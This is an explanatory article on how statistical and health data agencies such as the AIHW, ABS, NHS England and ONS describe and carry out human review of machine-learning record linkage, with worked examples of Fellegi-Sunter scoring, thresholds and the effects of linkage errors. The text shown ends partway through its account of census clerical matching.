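# Human review of machine-learning outputs in statistical and health data agencies

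## What these agencies use machine learning for, and what they rule out

A national statistics office counts and describes a country's people, businesses and economy. A health data agency does the same for illness, hospital care, medicines and deaths. They collect some of their data directly, through censuses and surveys. Much of the rest comes from copies of records that hospitals, tax offices, payment systems and death registries create in their own work. The agencies mostly produce tables, rates and research datasets without names, which ministers, health departments, researchers and journalists use.

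A statistical purpose means using data to describe groups, never to act on the person whom a record describes. A benefits office, by contrast, opens a person's record to decide something about that person, and a hospital opens it to treat them. If a statistician joins one Maria Rossi's hospital record to another Maria Rossi's death record, a death rate changes very slightly, but the same mistake at a benefits office stops a living woman's pension. Rules keep the two kinds of work apart, and in Australia they even bar the use of some linked health data for compliance checks.

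### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

In machine learning, software works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. In record linkage, which means finding records that belong to the same person, the examples can be old clerical decisions. Staff label several thousand record pairs "same person" or "different people", and the software finds the combination of names, birth dates and addresses that best reproduces those labels. It then gives each new pair a score that rises with the evidence that both records describe one person. Somebody still has to choose a threshold, the score at which the software accepts or rejects a pair without human review.

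This example uses ten hospital records with invented numbers. The agency wants to know which patients have died, so the software compares each record with the closest entry in the death register and scores the pair from 0 to 1. The last column gives the correct answer, which the agency would not normally have.

| Hospital record | Score | Same person as the death entry? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | yes |
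| B | 0.95 | yes |
| C | 0.91 | yes |
| D | 0.86 | no |
| E | 0.74 | yes |
| F | 0.62 | no |
| G | 0.55 | yes |
| H | 0.31 | no |
| I | 0.20 | no |
| J | 0.08 | no |

Five patients have died. With the threshold at 0.90, the software links A, B and C, all correctly, so precision (the share of links made that are correct) is 100%. E and G are missed links, so recall (the share of all true links that the software made) is three out of five, or 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 raises recall to 100% but reduces precision to five out of seven, about 71%, because D and F are now false links, each joining two different people's records as if they were one person's.

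No single threshold gets both figures to 100%, because a wrong pair can outscore a right one. Pair D might link a son to his dead father, who had the same name and address, while pair E might link two records of a woman who married and moved before she died. Clerical review uses two thresholds. The software accepts every pair scoring above 0.90, rejects every pair below 0.50, and sends the rest (D, E, F and G) to trained staff, who decide. If the staff get all four right, both figures reach 100% and the agency has reviewed four pairs by hand instead of ten.

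### The AIHW's promise

The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), Australia's national health data agency, publishes an AI transparency statement, a short public page on how it uses and controls AI. The uses listed include predictive modelling for health and welfare indicators, and trials of generative AI for drafting and summarising. Machine learning also helps the institute with four tasks more directly involved in producing statistics: linking data, protecting against privacy breaches, assessing data quality and validating datasets. Privacy protection here mostly means preventing disclosure, where someone learns a fact about an identifiable person from data that were meant to be anonymous. Validation means checking a dataset for missing, impossible or unlikely values before anyone uses it.

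The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) says it "does not use AI for service delivery decisions or any applications without human oversight." This could mean that it never uses AI for service delivery decisions, or only that it never does so without human oversight. The first reading is surely the intended one, since the AIHW collects and publishes data and does not hand out treatments, payments or places in care. The exclusion is therefore easy to believe, but it rules out something the institute has little occasion to do. The commitment also covers only the AIHW's own conduct, not that of a health department that builds something else with an AIHW dataset.

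The AIHW writes that "all AI-generated outputs are subject to human review" to ensure accuracy, accountability and ethical compliance. It does not explain who the reviewers are, how many items they check, what happens when they disagree with the software's result, or exactly what counts as an output. Its definition of AI counts predictions, classifications and the automation of routine tasks as outputs, "with varying levels of human oversight". Under that definition, the software's classification of a single record pair is an output, so a person would have to review every pair, which the AIHW probably does not mean.

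The National Health Funding Body (NHFB), an Australian agency concerned with public hospital funding, also promises in its *AI Transparency Statement* that a human will assess all outputs made with AI's help, again without describing the assessment.

The AIHW last recorded a review of its statement on 13 March 2025, and no newer text had appeared by June 2026. ANU Cybernetics' *AIHW*, a page in a university project that tracks these statements, has a revision history that starts in December 2025. The institute was then still promising two reviews a year, with the next due in August 2025. It later changed this to one review a year, with the next due on 13 March 2026, but had recorded no new review by June. The description may still be accurate, but it dates from early 2025.

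### What the ABS leaves out

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) issued its current *AI transparency statement* (2026) in July, just before the August census. The statement lists machine learning "to apply standard classifications to data". This is classification coding, which turns free text, such as a job description, into a code from an official list. The statement also lists generative AI for written work and a chatbot that answers questions about the census from a pre-written knowledge base. The bureau writes that, apart from the chatbot, the public have no direct contact with its AI and "will not be impacted" by it.

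The bureau evidently means direct effects on individuals, and in that sense its claim is fair. Nobody loses a payment because software coded "sparky" as the wrong kind of electrician. But the claim cannot be quite right for indirect effects, since governments use statistics to plan services and distribute money, and a systematic error in the codes would affect those decisions.

The ABS does not promise that people review the codes. It does promise staff review for possible future uses in testing and assurance, none of which would involve personal information. For its AI in general, it offers performance metrics, investigation of anomalies that users report, and periodic system reviews, all of which check the system rather than each item. The ABS promises less than the AIHW but is more specific about what it will do. The passage on future uses was added after July 2025. The July 2025 text,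 preserved in ANU Cybernetics' *ABS*, has the same line about the public but does not mention staff review.

Record linkage is also missing from the ABS's list, although the bureau links records across government datasets. The bureau may not use machine learning for linkage, or it may not count its linkage software as AI, and an outsider cannot tell which.

### What the Australian rule asks for

Both statements follow a policy of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets rules for technology in the federal government. The ABS has to comply with the policy, but the AIHW does not. The version in force since 15 December 2025 requires "non-corporate" federal bodies to apply the policy and only encourages "corporate" ones, which are legally separate from the Commonwealth, to do so (DTA 2025). The Department of Finance's *List of Commonwealth entities and companies* (2026) classifies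 the AIHW as a corporate entity, so its statement is voluntary. The DTA's *List of AI transparency statement URLs* (2026) includes the ABS but not the AIHW. In March 2026 the DTA (2026) counted 94 agencies that had to comply, all of which had published statements, and another 20 that had published voluntarily.

The DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires an agency to give its reasons for using or not using AI, and to classify its uses by type and field. The agency must disclose whether the public may interact with AI directly and whether AI may significantly affect them. It must also outline its monitoring, its safeguards and its compliance with the policy, give a contact, and update the page at least once a year. It does not have to list individual uses, and the standard does not explicitly require it to say who reviews what. An agency can include human review among its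 safeguards and choose how much detail to give.

The types come from the DTA's *Appendix D*, and they show roughly where a data agency parts from a benefits office. "Decision-making and administrative action" covers AI that makes, or substantially and directly informs, a decision that could affect someone's rights or interests, such as benefit determinations, risk scoring and case triage. "Analytics" covers finding patterns and making forecasts, with anomaly detection and predictive modelling among the examples. Fraud detection is there too, which makes the border look rather thin. A model that scores households for risk is analytics while it feeds a table. Give the same scores to a caseworker and it is decision-making. (The law has its own tests for when a decision counts as automated.)

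The AIHW wrote its statement under the 2024 version of the DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, which asked agencies to classify uses where the public might interact with AI, or be significantly affected by it, "without a human intermediary or intervention". *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026), by researchers at an Australian centre for the study of automated decisions, reports on 110 statements read by a member of the team. Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the standard, so a reader cannot tell whether AI has no effect on the public, a small effect, or a large one with a human somewhere in the process. Another 14 did not address human oversight, and seven of those came from bodies that were using AI. The current standard asks about contact and impact separately, which removes some of the ambiguity.

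### What a statement cannot prove

Each agency writes its own statement, and the DTA's *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026) states that the agency is responsible for the content. Weatherall and colleagues point out that neither the policy nor the standard sets a consequence for breaking it, and that courts are reluctant to enforce a mere policy. Lucy Poole, the DTA official in charge of the policy, told Information Age in 2025 that agencies only had to give "an overview of their intended AI use".

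The gap that matters most here is between having a reviewer and having a review that works. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, examined 101 statements with a median length of 498 words. They found some mention of monitoring in 92% of them. But writing about welfare agencies, which all lean on the "human in the loop", they note that the statements confirm a human's presence and generally omit the review protocol and the intervention rate, meaning how often the human changes the result. Without that rate a reader cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from one who clicks "accept" all day. (A low rate would not settle it either, since the software might simply be good.)

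An agency's statement about AI can also mislead without being false. The government's definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so Pan and colleagues found agencies leaving out software that follows fixed rules, even though those rules can come from a model trained on data. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information, found an example while checking the websites of 23 agencies with legal power to automate decisions. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* describes a regulator whose statement ruled out AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The regulator's online portal was calculating fees automatically, which the OAIC learned only from outside evidence. The statement was accurate because a fee calculator is not AI, but it would still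 have misled readers.

The agencies may have better records internally. Under criteria printed with the DTA's *Appendix A*, the policy covers AI designed to use personal data, and agencies subject to the register requirement must list that AI in an internal register. They can choose whether to publish the register.

### Four meanings of "reviewed"

An agency that says people review its machine-learning outputs could mean any of four things, and they catch very different errors.

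It could mean that a person looks at every item. This catches any mistake the reviewer is able to recognise.

Human review could mean that a person checks only the uncertain items, like D, E, F and G in the table above. This puts the effort where the software is weakest, but nobody sees the mistakes it made with high confidence scores. If the son with his father's name had scored 0.96, for example, he would have been recorded as dead.

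Human review could mean checking a random sample, which is more useful for measuring errors than for removing them. Suppose staff check 1,000 of five million links and find 12 wrong. This suggests that about 1.2% of all the links are false, or about 60,000, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30,000 to 100,000. Staff can correct the 12, but they don't know which of the unchecked links are false. They also can't use the sample to estimate how many links were missed, because it includes only links that were made.

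It could also mean that a person checks only whether the totals in the final table make sense. That person would notice a collapse in recorded deaths, but not errors that cancel out. If the threshold in the example is 0.70, the software links A, B, C, D and E, which gives the correct total of five deaths. But D is alive, and the software has missed G, who is dead. These errors hardly matter for a national total, but they do matter to a researcher studying what happened to D and G.

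People cannot review every pair of records in a national-scale linkage. Two files of 20 million records each contain 400 trillion possible pairs. Software can discard nearly all of these without scoring them, because the records have nothing in common. If it keeps just ten candidates for each record in one file, 200 million pairs remain. At 30 seconds a pair, reviewing them all would take about 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for a thousand people, and most of that time would go to pairs with obvious answers. The AIHW's "all outputs" can therefore hold for linkage at that scale only if an output is something much larger than a decision about one pair, such as a finished dataset or a published table. In that case, software alone has settled most of the pairs inside it.

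## How software decides whether two records belong to the same person

If every record carried a correct identity number, linking records would require little more than looking up the number. England comes close to this because NHS patients have a ten-digit NHS number, but some records lack the number and others carry the wrong one. Harron, Doidge and Goldstein (2020), in *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies*, mention system errors that gave twins the same number. Outside the health service, the best identifiers two files have in common are often names, birth dates and addresses. These are less reliable because different people can have the same details, and people change or misspell them.

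The simplest way to use such details is a fixed rule, such as "link two records if sex, date of birth and postcode all agree". Statisticians call this deterministic linkage. Rules are easy to run and explain, but each can only accept or reject a pair, and covering every case would take too many of them. Ten fields that can each agree, disagree or be missing give 59,049 combinations. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* rejects rules partly because of the number of combinations and partly because rules tend to miss links. The ministry's analysts instead wrote Splink, a free software package that scores each pair. *A case study of using Splink* (Cleaton, Hall and colleagues, 2024) describes its use to find duplicate census returns in England and Wales.

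### Cleaning and blocking

The Ministry of Justice (2026) runs Splink every week on justice datasets that hold tens to hundreds of millions of records each. Each run starts with cleaning, and scoring comes fairly late. Software puts dates into one format, splits full names into forename and surname, and checks that postcodes have a valid form. It also adds phonetic codes, which are the same for names that sound alike, such as Smith and Smyth. Staff look for placeholder values when they take on a new dataset. If clerks type 1 January 1900 whenever they don't know a birth date, thousands of strangers will have the same recorded birth date, and the software will treat that as strong evidence that they are one person.

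The software next compares only pairs of records that already have something in common, a step called blocking. Two files of one million people contain a trillion possible pairs. If one in 20,000 of those pairs shares a date of birth, blocking on that date leaves about 50 million to compare.

Blocking can discard true matches. Suppose the same million people appear in both files, and typing errors make the two birth dates differ for 5% of them. A rule that only compares records with the same birth date then discards 50,000 true pairs before the software scores them. Agencies therefore use several blocking rules and keep a pair that passes any of them. A second rule, "same surname and same postcode", might recover 36,000 of the 50,000. The other 14,000 would stay unlinked whatever the score threshold, and clerical reviewers would not see them.

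It is difficult to measure how many true pairs blocking misses. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues, 2019) discusses a method borrowed from counting wild animals. For example, one blocking rule might find 900 true pairs and another 800, with 760 found by both. If the rules miss pairs independently, the total is about 900 × 800 ÷ 760, or 947, and the two rules together have missed about seven. But they rarely do. A woman who marries and moves can change her surname and postcode at the same time, so a rule based on surname and one based on postcode both miss the match, and the estimate comes out too low. The method also requires someone to identify every true pair that each rule finds, which Dasylva and colleagues, most of them at Statistics Canada, consider prohibitively expensive for files of millions.

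### Comparing fields

For each remaining pair, software compares the records field by field. The simplest comparison checks only whether two values are identical. A graded comparison measures how similar two strings are, so "Jon" and "John" count as near agreement. But spelling is an imperfect guide to identity. On one common scale from 0 to 1, "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50 (Dasanaike 2026, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*).

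The software then assigns a weight to each agreement and disagreement between the two records. A matching birth date, for example, is much stronger evidence that they belong to the same person than a matching sex. Most probabilistic linkage software, including Splink, calculates these weights using a model that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969.

### The Fellegi-Sunter model

The model gives each field two probabilities:

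- **m** is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It falls short of 1 because people move house and clerks make typing errors.
- **u** is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It measures coincidence.

Agreement on a field multiplies the odds that the records belong to one person by m/u. Disagreement multiplies them by (1−m)/(1−u), which is normally less than 1. Software usually takes logarithms to base 2, so that it can add instead of multiplying:

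weight for agreement = log₂(m/u)

weight for disagreement = log₂((1−m)/(1−u))

The match weight of a pair is the sum over its fields, and each extra point doubles the odds. These are the weights for five fields with invented but plausible values:

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.95 | 0.00005 | +14.2 | −4.3 |
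| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.0001 | +13.0 | −2.3 |
| Forename | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |

The calculation also requires the prior odds, which are the odds that two records belong to the same person before any fields are compared. With the two files of one million people, each record has one true match among a million candidates, so the prior odds are about one in a million, or −19.9 points.

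Now take a pair in which surname, date of birth and sex agree but postcode does not. (Leave forename aside for the moment.) The weights come to 9.8 + 14.2 + 1.0 − 2.3 = 22.7, which beats the prior by just under three points. In odds:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 900 × 19,000 × 1.98 × 0.2 ≈ 6.8

Odds of 6.8 to 1 are a probability of 0.87. With the earlier thresholds of 0.90 and 0.50, this pair goes to clerical review.

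Counting pairs shows where the 6.8 comes from. Across the two files, about 169,000 true pairs should show this pattern, mostly because the person has moved. About 25,000 pairs of strangers should also show it by coincidence, because there are a trillion comparisons. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 6.8.

Using a single u for all surnames is a simplification. With m at 0.90, agreement on a surname that one person in 100 has adds 6.5 points, while agreement on a surname that one in 100,000 has adds 16.5. Software can adjust for this, and the adjustment helps most with rare names, but Dasylva and colleagues point out that the frequency of a rare name is hard to estimate.

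### Why the model links twins

Twin sisters live with their parents, and one twin's record is in the first file while the other's is in the second. The records agree on surname, date of birth, sex and postcode, and disagree only on forename. The weights add up to 9.8 + 14.2 + 1.0 + 13.0 − 3.3 = 34.7, and subtracting 19.9 for the prior leaves almost 15 points. That gives odds of about 27,000 to 1 that the records belong to the same person, so the software would link two different people.

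The model assumes that, once you know whether two records belong to the same person, agreement on one field doesn't affect the chance of agreement on another. For records from different people, it therefore multiplies the chances of agreement on the four fields (0.001 × 0.00005 × 0.5 × 0.0001), which predicts two or three pairs that agree on all four in a trillion. This assumption fails for twins, who share a surname, a birthday and an address because they are twins, not through separate coincidences.

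Suppose the million people include 2,000 pairs of same-sex twins who live together. Each pair of twins produces two wrong record pairs across the files, which makes about 4,000 wrong pairs, whereas the model predicts two or three. About 68,000 true pairs show the same pattern, because in the table one true pair in ten disagrees on forename. The odds should therefore be about 17 to 1, so the independence assumption has inflated them roughly 1,600 times.

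Odds of 17 to 1 are a probability of about 0.94, so the twins would still pass a threshold of 0.90. The remaining problem is that the comparison treats "Liz" versus "Elizabeth" the same as "Anna" versus "Elizabeth". If completely different forenames occur in only 1% of true pairs, a graded comparison, which scores the two cases separately, cuts the odds to about 1.7 to 1, and the twins go to a reviewer. Without these two corrections, the software links the twins without review, and the agency's staff spend their time checking people who have moved house.

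Twins are an extreme case of a general problem. Dasylva and colleagues write that the independence assumption has often failed in real data and biased the estimates, for instance because a person's forename and surname are related. Statisticians can add terms for fields that agree together, but it may then be impossible to estimate all the unknown values, however many pairs the data contain. How much this matters depends on how the agency uses the scores. Doidge, Christen and Harron (2021), in *Quality assessment in data linkage*, note that weights seem fairly robust for ranking pairs, while turning them into probabilities takes stronger assumptions. A pair scoring 0.99 is probably more likely to be correct than one scoring 0.90, but that doesn't mean that 99 in 100 pairs scoring 0.99 are correct.

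### Estimating m and u without labels

Agencies usually don't know which pairs are true, so they can't count how often each field agrees among true and false pairs. Splink and similar packages instead use expectation maximisation, which starts with rough guesses for m, u and the share of pairs that are true, then refines them by repeating two steps.

In the expectation step, the software uses the current guesses to calculate each pair's probability of being true, as in the example above. In the maximisation step, it recounts the pairs in fractions, so the pair with a probability of 0.87 counts as 0.87 of a true pair and 0.13 of a false one. The new m for postcode is the sum of the probabilities of all pairs whose postcodes agree, divided by the sum of the probabilities of all pairs. The new u comes from the same division, using each pair's probability of being false instead. The software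 repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

This works because true pairs tend to agree on several fields at once, while most coincidental agreements involve only one. The procedure finds a group of pairs that agree on many fields and treats them as the true pairs. But the records of relatives who live together also agree on several fields, and some of these pairs end up in that group. The independence assumption can therefore distort m and u as well as the final sum.

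The Ministry of Justice estimates the values in its matching model about once a year, or when the data change materially, and keeps them fixed from one weekly run to the next. A shift in the results is then more likely to come from the incoming data than from the model.

### From scores to persons

The choice of threshold depends on what the links are for. Doidge and colleagues contrast tracing everyone exposed to an infection, where staff can remove false links later, with writing to people about a sensitive illness, where a false link means a letter goes to the wrong person.

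Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, measured the trade-off between false and missed links on about 417,000 English hospital records. They plotted the match weights in a histogram, inspected the kinds of pair that each candidate threshold would accept by hand, and chose a threshold of 21.5. For admissions between 1998 and 2003, raising it to 30 cut the false-link rate from 3.6% to 2.5% but nearly tripled the missed-link rate, from 2.4% to 6.8%. The Ministry of Justice publishes person identifiers at three thresholds, and each analyst picks one.

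The last step, clustering, groups linked pairs into people by joining all records connected by a chain of links. If A links to B and B links to C, all three are treated as one person, even if A and C scored badly together or never passed a blocking rule. This recovers some missed links, but a single false link can also merge whole groups of records that belong to different people.

Suppose two women are named Maria Rossi, one with five records and the other with four, all correctly linked. Those records form 16 within-person pairs. One false link between the two women merges all nine records into a single person with 36 pairs, 20 of them wrong. Precision, the share of linked pairs that are correct, drops from 100% to 44%.

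Ministry staff look for such accidents each week by checking whether clusters have become unexpectedly large and reviewing charts of match weights and of how complete the identifying fields are. Because they are reviewing the product as a whole, they should catch a faulty blocking rule that has merged thousands of people, but they have little chance of noticing that two Marias were merged by mistake.

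### Classifiers and language models

A supervised classifier is trained on labelled pairs of records and, unlike the Fellegi-Sunter model, does not have to treat the fields as independent. If the training pairs include enough twins, the classifier can learn that a different forename matters much more when all the other fields agree.

Good labelled examples are hard to get. Twins are so rare that a random sample of a few thousand pairs may contain none, so staff have to pick difficult pairs on purpose. The people who label the pairs also see the same imperfect names and dates as the software, and a classifier that learns from their mistakes will repeat them. In 2021, Doidge and colleagues accepted that classifiers may outperform the older methods given enough labels, but they found few large comparisons under varied conditions. They thought the quality of the identifying data, and the staff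 and computers available, mattered more than the choice of method.

Pre-trained language models may remove much of the need for labels, because they have already learned from huge collections of text that, for example, "Bill" can be short for "William". *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) uses this knowledge to link records. An embedding model turns each record into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the method picks the 30 candidates closest to the record being matched. It picks another 30 by comparing short letter sequences, which catches misspellings. Another model then processes the record together with each candidate and scores the pair, and the method selects the candidate with the highest score.

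The January paper compared the method with fastLink, a Fellegi-Sunter package, and fuzzylink, which asks a large language model to label pairs and trains a classifier on its answers. Dasanaike wrote his own version of fuzzylink for the test. The figures are the share of queries that each method linked to the correct record:

| Task | fastLink | fuzzylink | EnsembleLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| City names on loan applications | 71.3% | 71.7% | 90.1% |
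| Political candidates to voter records | 23.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| Organisations to campaign finance records | 28.2% | 92.2% | 96.1% |
| Party names to English translations | 9.6% | 39.1% | 84.3% |

Dasanaike found that extra training on 25 to 300 labelled pairs did not consistently improve results, but tested this on a smaller model than the one used for the table.

These results don't justify dropping Splink at statistics offices. The tasks consist largely of messy names, without the birth dates that contribute most to matching in population data. The test also made every method return exactly one answer per query, so it could not measure how well a method leaves a record unlinked when it has no match. That matters a great deal when an agency compares hospital patients with a death register, since most of the patients are alive.

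Dasanaike's October 2026 follow-up is more useful here because it adds Splink to the comparison and includes a task much closer to an agency's. The task was to search a file of one million for North Carolina voters who had moved, using name and birth year, and every method linked nearly all of them correctly. In a harder version, one voter in five had no true match in the file. With cutoffs that needed no labels, fastLink and Splink did better than EnsembleLink on this version but worse on every other benchmark. EnsembleLink did far better on names in different scripts. In simulations, it also did better when forename and surname were swapped, but it had little advantage with misspellings, nicknames or missing values. With full records, the methods performed similarly.

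The October version still needs some labels to find the best cutoff. Using a fixed cutoff without labels lowered its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 1.5 points on average. Fuzzylink won some tasks when its language model could label pairs from the test data, but mostly lost that lead when it had to learn from separate data. Doidge and colleagues advise against using F1 to compare linkage methods because it depends on how many links each method makes. This objection matters little for gaps as wide as those for foreign scripts, but it matters more where the methods score similarly, as they do on voter records and probably on much of what a statistics office links.

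### NHS England's Master Person Service

National systems can be much simpler than this. NHS England, which runs England's health service, uses the Master Person Service to assign a person identifier to each record. NHS Digital's *Technical details of the data linkage algorithm* describes a sequence of fixed rules, with no weights learned from data.

The service first looks for the record's NHS number and date of birth in the Personal Demographics Service, a register of about 80 million patient records. This step is enough for more than 99% of hospital records. If the date of birth only partly matches, for instance because someone swapped the day and month, the service also checks the name or the first half of the postcode.

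For the remainder, the service uses blocking to find up to 50 candidates and gives each a score from 0 to 100, the plain average of its similarity on name, date of birth, sex and postcode. It accepts the highest-scoring candidate unless another is within five points, in which case it rejects them all. For example, if the top two candidates score 95 and 91, it makes no link. There is no minimum score, although the blocking rules keep nearly all candidates above 50. A plain average is a strange way to combine this evidence because it gives sex as much influence as date of birth, whereas in the Fellegi-Sunter example agreement on sex earned one point and agreement on date of birth earned 14.

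Hospital data contain no names, so at this stage a candidate must match exactly on date of birth, sex and postcode, and every candidate scores 100. If one of the twin sisters arrives at hospital without her NHS number, both sisters qualify and the service rejects both. It then gives the hospital record a one-time identifier that links it to no other record. The service therefore misses a correct link, whereas the simple Fellegi-Sunter calculation made a false one. NHS Digital describes no step in which the case goes to a person.

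The Clinical Practice Research Datalink is a large research collection of general practitioners' records, which NHS England links to hospital admissions. A recent change in the linkage method shows how hard it is to tell whether linkage has improved. NHS England previously used eight rules, the loosest of which accepted a match on NHS number alone. *Linking primary care data from Clinical Practice Research Datalink to secondary care* (Chan, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) compares the last release under those rules, from January 2022, with the first under their replacement, the Master Person Service, from November 2024. In the larger of the Datalink's two databases, the share of eligible patient records that also appeared in hospital data rose from 72.1% to 79.0%.

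But the definition of "eligible" had changed. Under the old rules, a record was eligible if it had an NHS number in the right format. Now it is eligible only if the service has matched it to a person. The change excluded about 2.5 million previously eligible records, only 168,316 of which had ever appeared in hospital data. Removing those records from the 2022 figures, with the links unchanged, raises the rate from 72.1% to 77.1%, so the new definition explains about five of the seven points. Better linkage can explain only part of the other two, because the later release also covered almost three more years in which patients could go to hospital.

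The new definition is still an improvement because it stops researchers from counting unlinkable people as healthy. But Chan and colleagues go too far when they infer that an eligible patient without a hospital record has never been admitted. The hospital's copy may have failed to match, like the twin's. They acknowledge that a missing birth date automatically makes the match fail, and that nobody has checked which groups of patients the new method loses.

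The service had already replaced an older identifier in the hospital data in 2021. Stone (2023), in *Which people are most affected by changes to data linkage methodology?*, compared the old and new identifiers across 979 million records and found 91% unchanged. Among the rest, the new method merged 6.5 million old identities into 2.5 million people and split 0.4 million others into 1.1 million. Without a correct answer to compare against, nobody can tell how many of those merges and splits fixed errors.

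NHS England is building a Splink model as an alternative to the service, according to its *Probabilistic Linkage Model*. In *Probabilistic Linkage Pipeline Improving Linkage Quality and Explainability in Healthcare*, Laidler, Imaz Blanco and Balasubramanian (2025) report a preliminary gain in linkage quality of "up to 19%", but their abstract does not define quality. They had staff review the records where the two methods gave different results. This is a sensible way to compare the methods, but it cannot reveal errors common to both.

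### What linkage errors do to statistics

Small error rates can distort results because researchers often treat a link, or its absence, as a fact about a person. Harron and colleagues describe a study that linked prisoners to a death register. Of 311 people who had died in prison, the linkage found 275 (88%). Of 7,558 who were still alive in prison, it wrongly linked 23 (0.3%) to a death. If 2% of one group of prisoners and 4% of another had really died, and these error rates applied equally to both groups, the study would record death rates of about 2.1% and 3.8%, and a doubled risk would look like an 85% increase.

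Errors also change the apparent number of people, because a missed link can split one patient into two, each with a shorter history, and a false link can merge two patients into one. In *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) tested the three rules then in use for English hospital data on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care, where a separately checked identifier showed which records belonged to the same patient. About 0.2% of the links were false, but the rules missed 4.1% of the true ones, so the data understated readmissions by 3.8%.

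After adjustment for age and other factors, the odds of a missed link were 3.6 times as high for Black children as for white children, and the odds of a false link were 4.1 times as high. The second figure is imprecise because false links were rare.

In their 2017 study of general hospital records, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found the following missed-link rates under the same kind of rules:

| Patient group | 1998–2003 | 2004–2009 | 2010–2015 |
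|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Black | 7.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Asian | 7.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Chinese or other | 11.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Address outside England | 69.4% | 66.3% | 31.6% |

Better data removed most of the error over time, but the rules still missed many links for patients from outside England, who often had no NHS number. Adding a Fellegi-Sunter step cut the missed-link rate for these patients in the last period from 31.6% to 0.8%.

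These errors distorted the results for homeless patients. The rules split 782 patients of no fixed abode into 1,031 apparent patients. Because many of their return visits appeared to be by new patients, their odds of readmission relative to patients from less deprived areas were estimated at 0.40 instead of 0.58. A health service using those figures to plan care for homeless people would have planned too little. Adding the scoring step reduced the count to 787. The close agreement with 782 slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers built their reference answer with a similar scoring method, although they gave it extra information such as diagnoses and ethnic group.

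The evidence is weaker for deprivation than for ethnicity or mobility. The summary of the 2017 study lists deprived areas among those with more missed links, but in the study's most recent period the rate was 0.3% for both the most deprived fifth and everyone else. In children's intensive care, the most deprived third had lower odds of a missed link than the least deprived. Missing information was a much clearer warning sign, as children whose deprivation level was unknown, usually because their record lacked a postcode, had about three times the odds of a missed link.

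## How people review uncertain record pairs, and how accurate they are

The most complete public account of clerical review comes from the 2021 census of England and Wales. After the census, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran a separate voluntary survey, the Census Coverage Survey, to find out how many people the census had missed. Staff and software then looked for each survey respondent in the census. The ONS describes this work in *Linkage methods for Census 2021 in England and Wales* (2022).

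The population estimate uses capture-recapture. If the census counts 900 people in an area, the survey counts 800, and 720 appear in both, the estimated population is 900 × 800 ÷ 720, or 1,000. If the linkage misses 5% of the people who appear in both, it finds only 684 of them and the estimate rises to 1,053. False links lower the estimate. Because a 1% linkage error changes the estimate by about 1%, the ONS set targets of at least 99.90% precision and 99.75% recall. Even at 99.75% recall with no false links, the estimate for a country of 60 million would be about 150,000 too high.

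### From fixed rules to a shortlist of 15

The software started with 35 fixed rules. One required forename, surname, date of birth, sex and postcode to agree, while others tolerated a misspelling or a nickname. Every record went through all 35 rules, even if an early one had already found a match. This exposed conflicts, such as one census record matching two survey records, which the software passed to a person. *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy* (Shipsey and Edwards, 2021), the plan for the work, mentions twins at one address and a father and son with the same name as cases this should catch. Three of the rules made too many false links, so staff reviewed every pair those rules produced.

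A Fellegi-Sunter model then scored pairs of records with the same postcode. If a pair scored highly but no rule had matched it, a person decided whether to link it, because the ONS had found a few false links even among the highest scores. If a record in an automatically linked pair also scored highly with another record, both pairs went to review. The ONS used staff decisions to update the model's m values as the review progressed.

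Next, reviewers examined pairs of matched households in which someone was still unlinked. For each pair, a reviewer saw all the unlinked people from both households, along with the links already made. These links help because a daughter whose name and birth date are both garbled is much easier to recognise when her parents and brother have already matched.

Two models then searched for candidates for the survey respondents for whom nobody had found a census record. One was a more elaborate Fellegi-Sunter model, which could, for example, compare one record's surname with the other's middle name. The other was a gradient-boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The software took the best candidates from each model until it had 15 different census records, which worked better than taking all 15 from one model. A reviewer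 then picked the right record or declared that the person had none.

The gradient-boosted model made no links, but it limited which records the reviewer could choose from. The reviewer never saw the correct record if the model ranked it sixteenth or lower.

### What the 50 matchers did

The ONS employed 50 clerical matchers, including nine experts and four supervisors. Shipsey and Edwards give an example of a pair that needs human review. The census lists Catherine Elizabeth Williams, born on 10 September 1972, in Flat A at 16 Grove Road. The survey lists Katy Vvillaivis, born on 9 October 1972, in the ground floor apartment at the same address. A person can recognise the nickname, the swapped day and month, and the surname misread by a scanner. An automatic rule loose enough to link this pair would also link too many records that belong to different people.

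The matchers could see more information than the main scoring model used. They could view alternative addresses, marital status, ethnicity, occupation, the other people in the household and, for paper responses, an image of the form.

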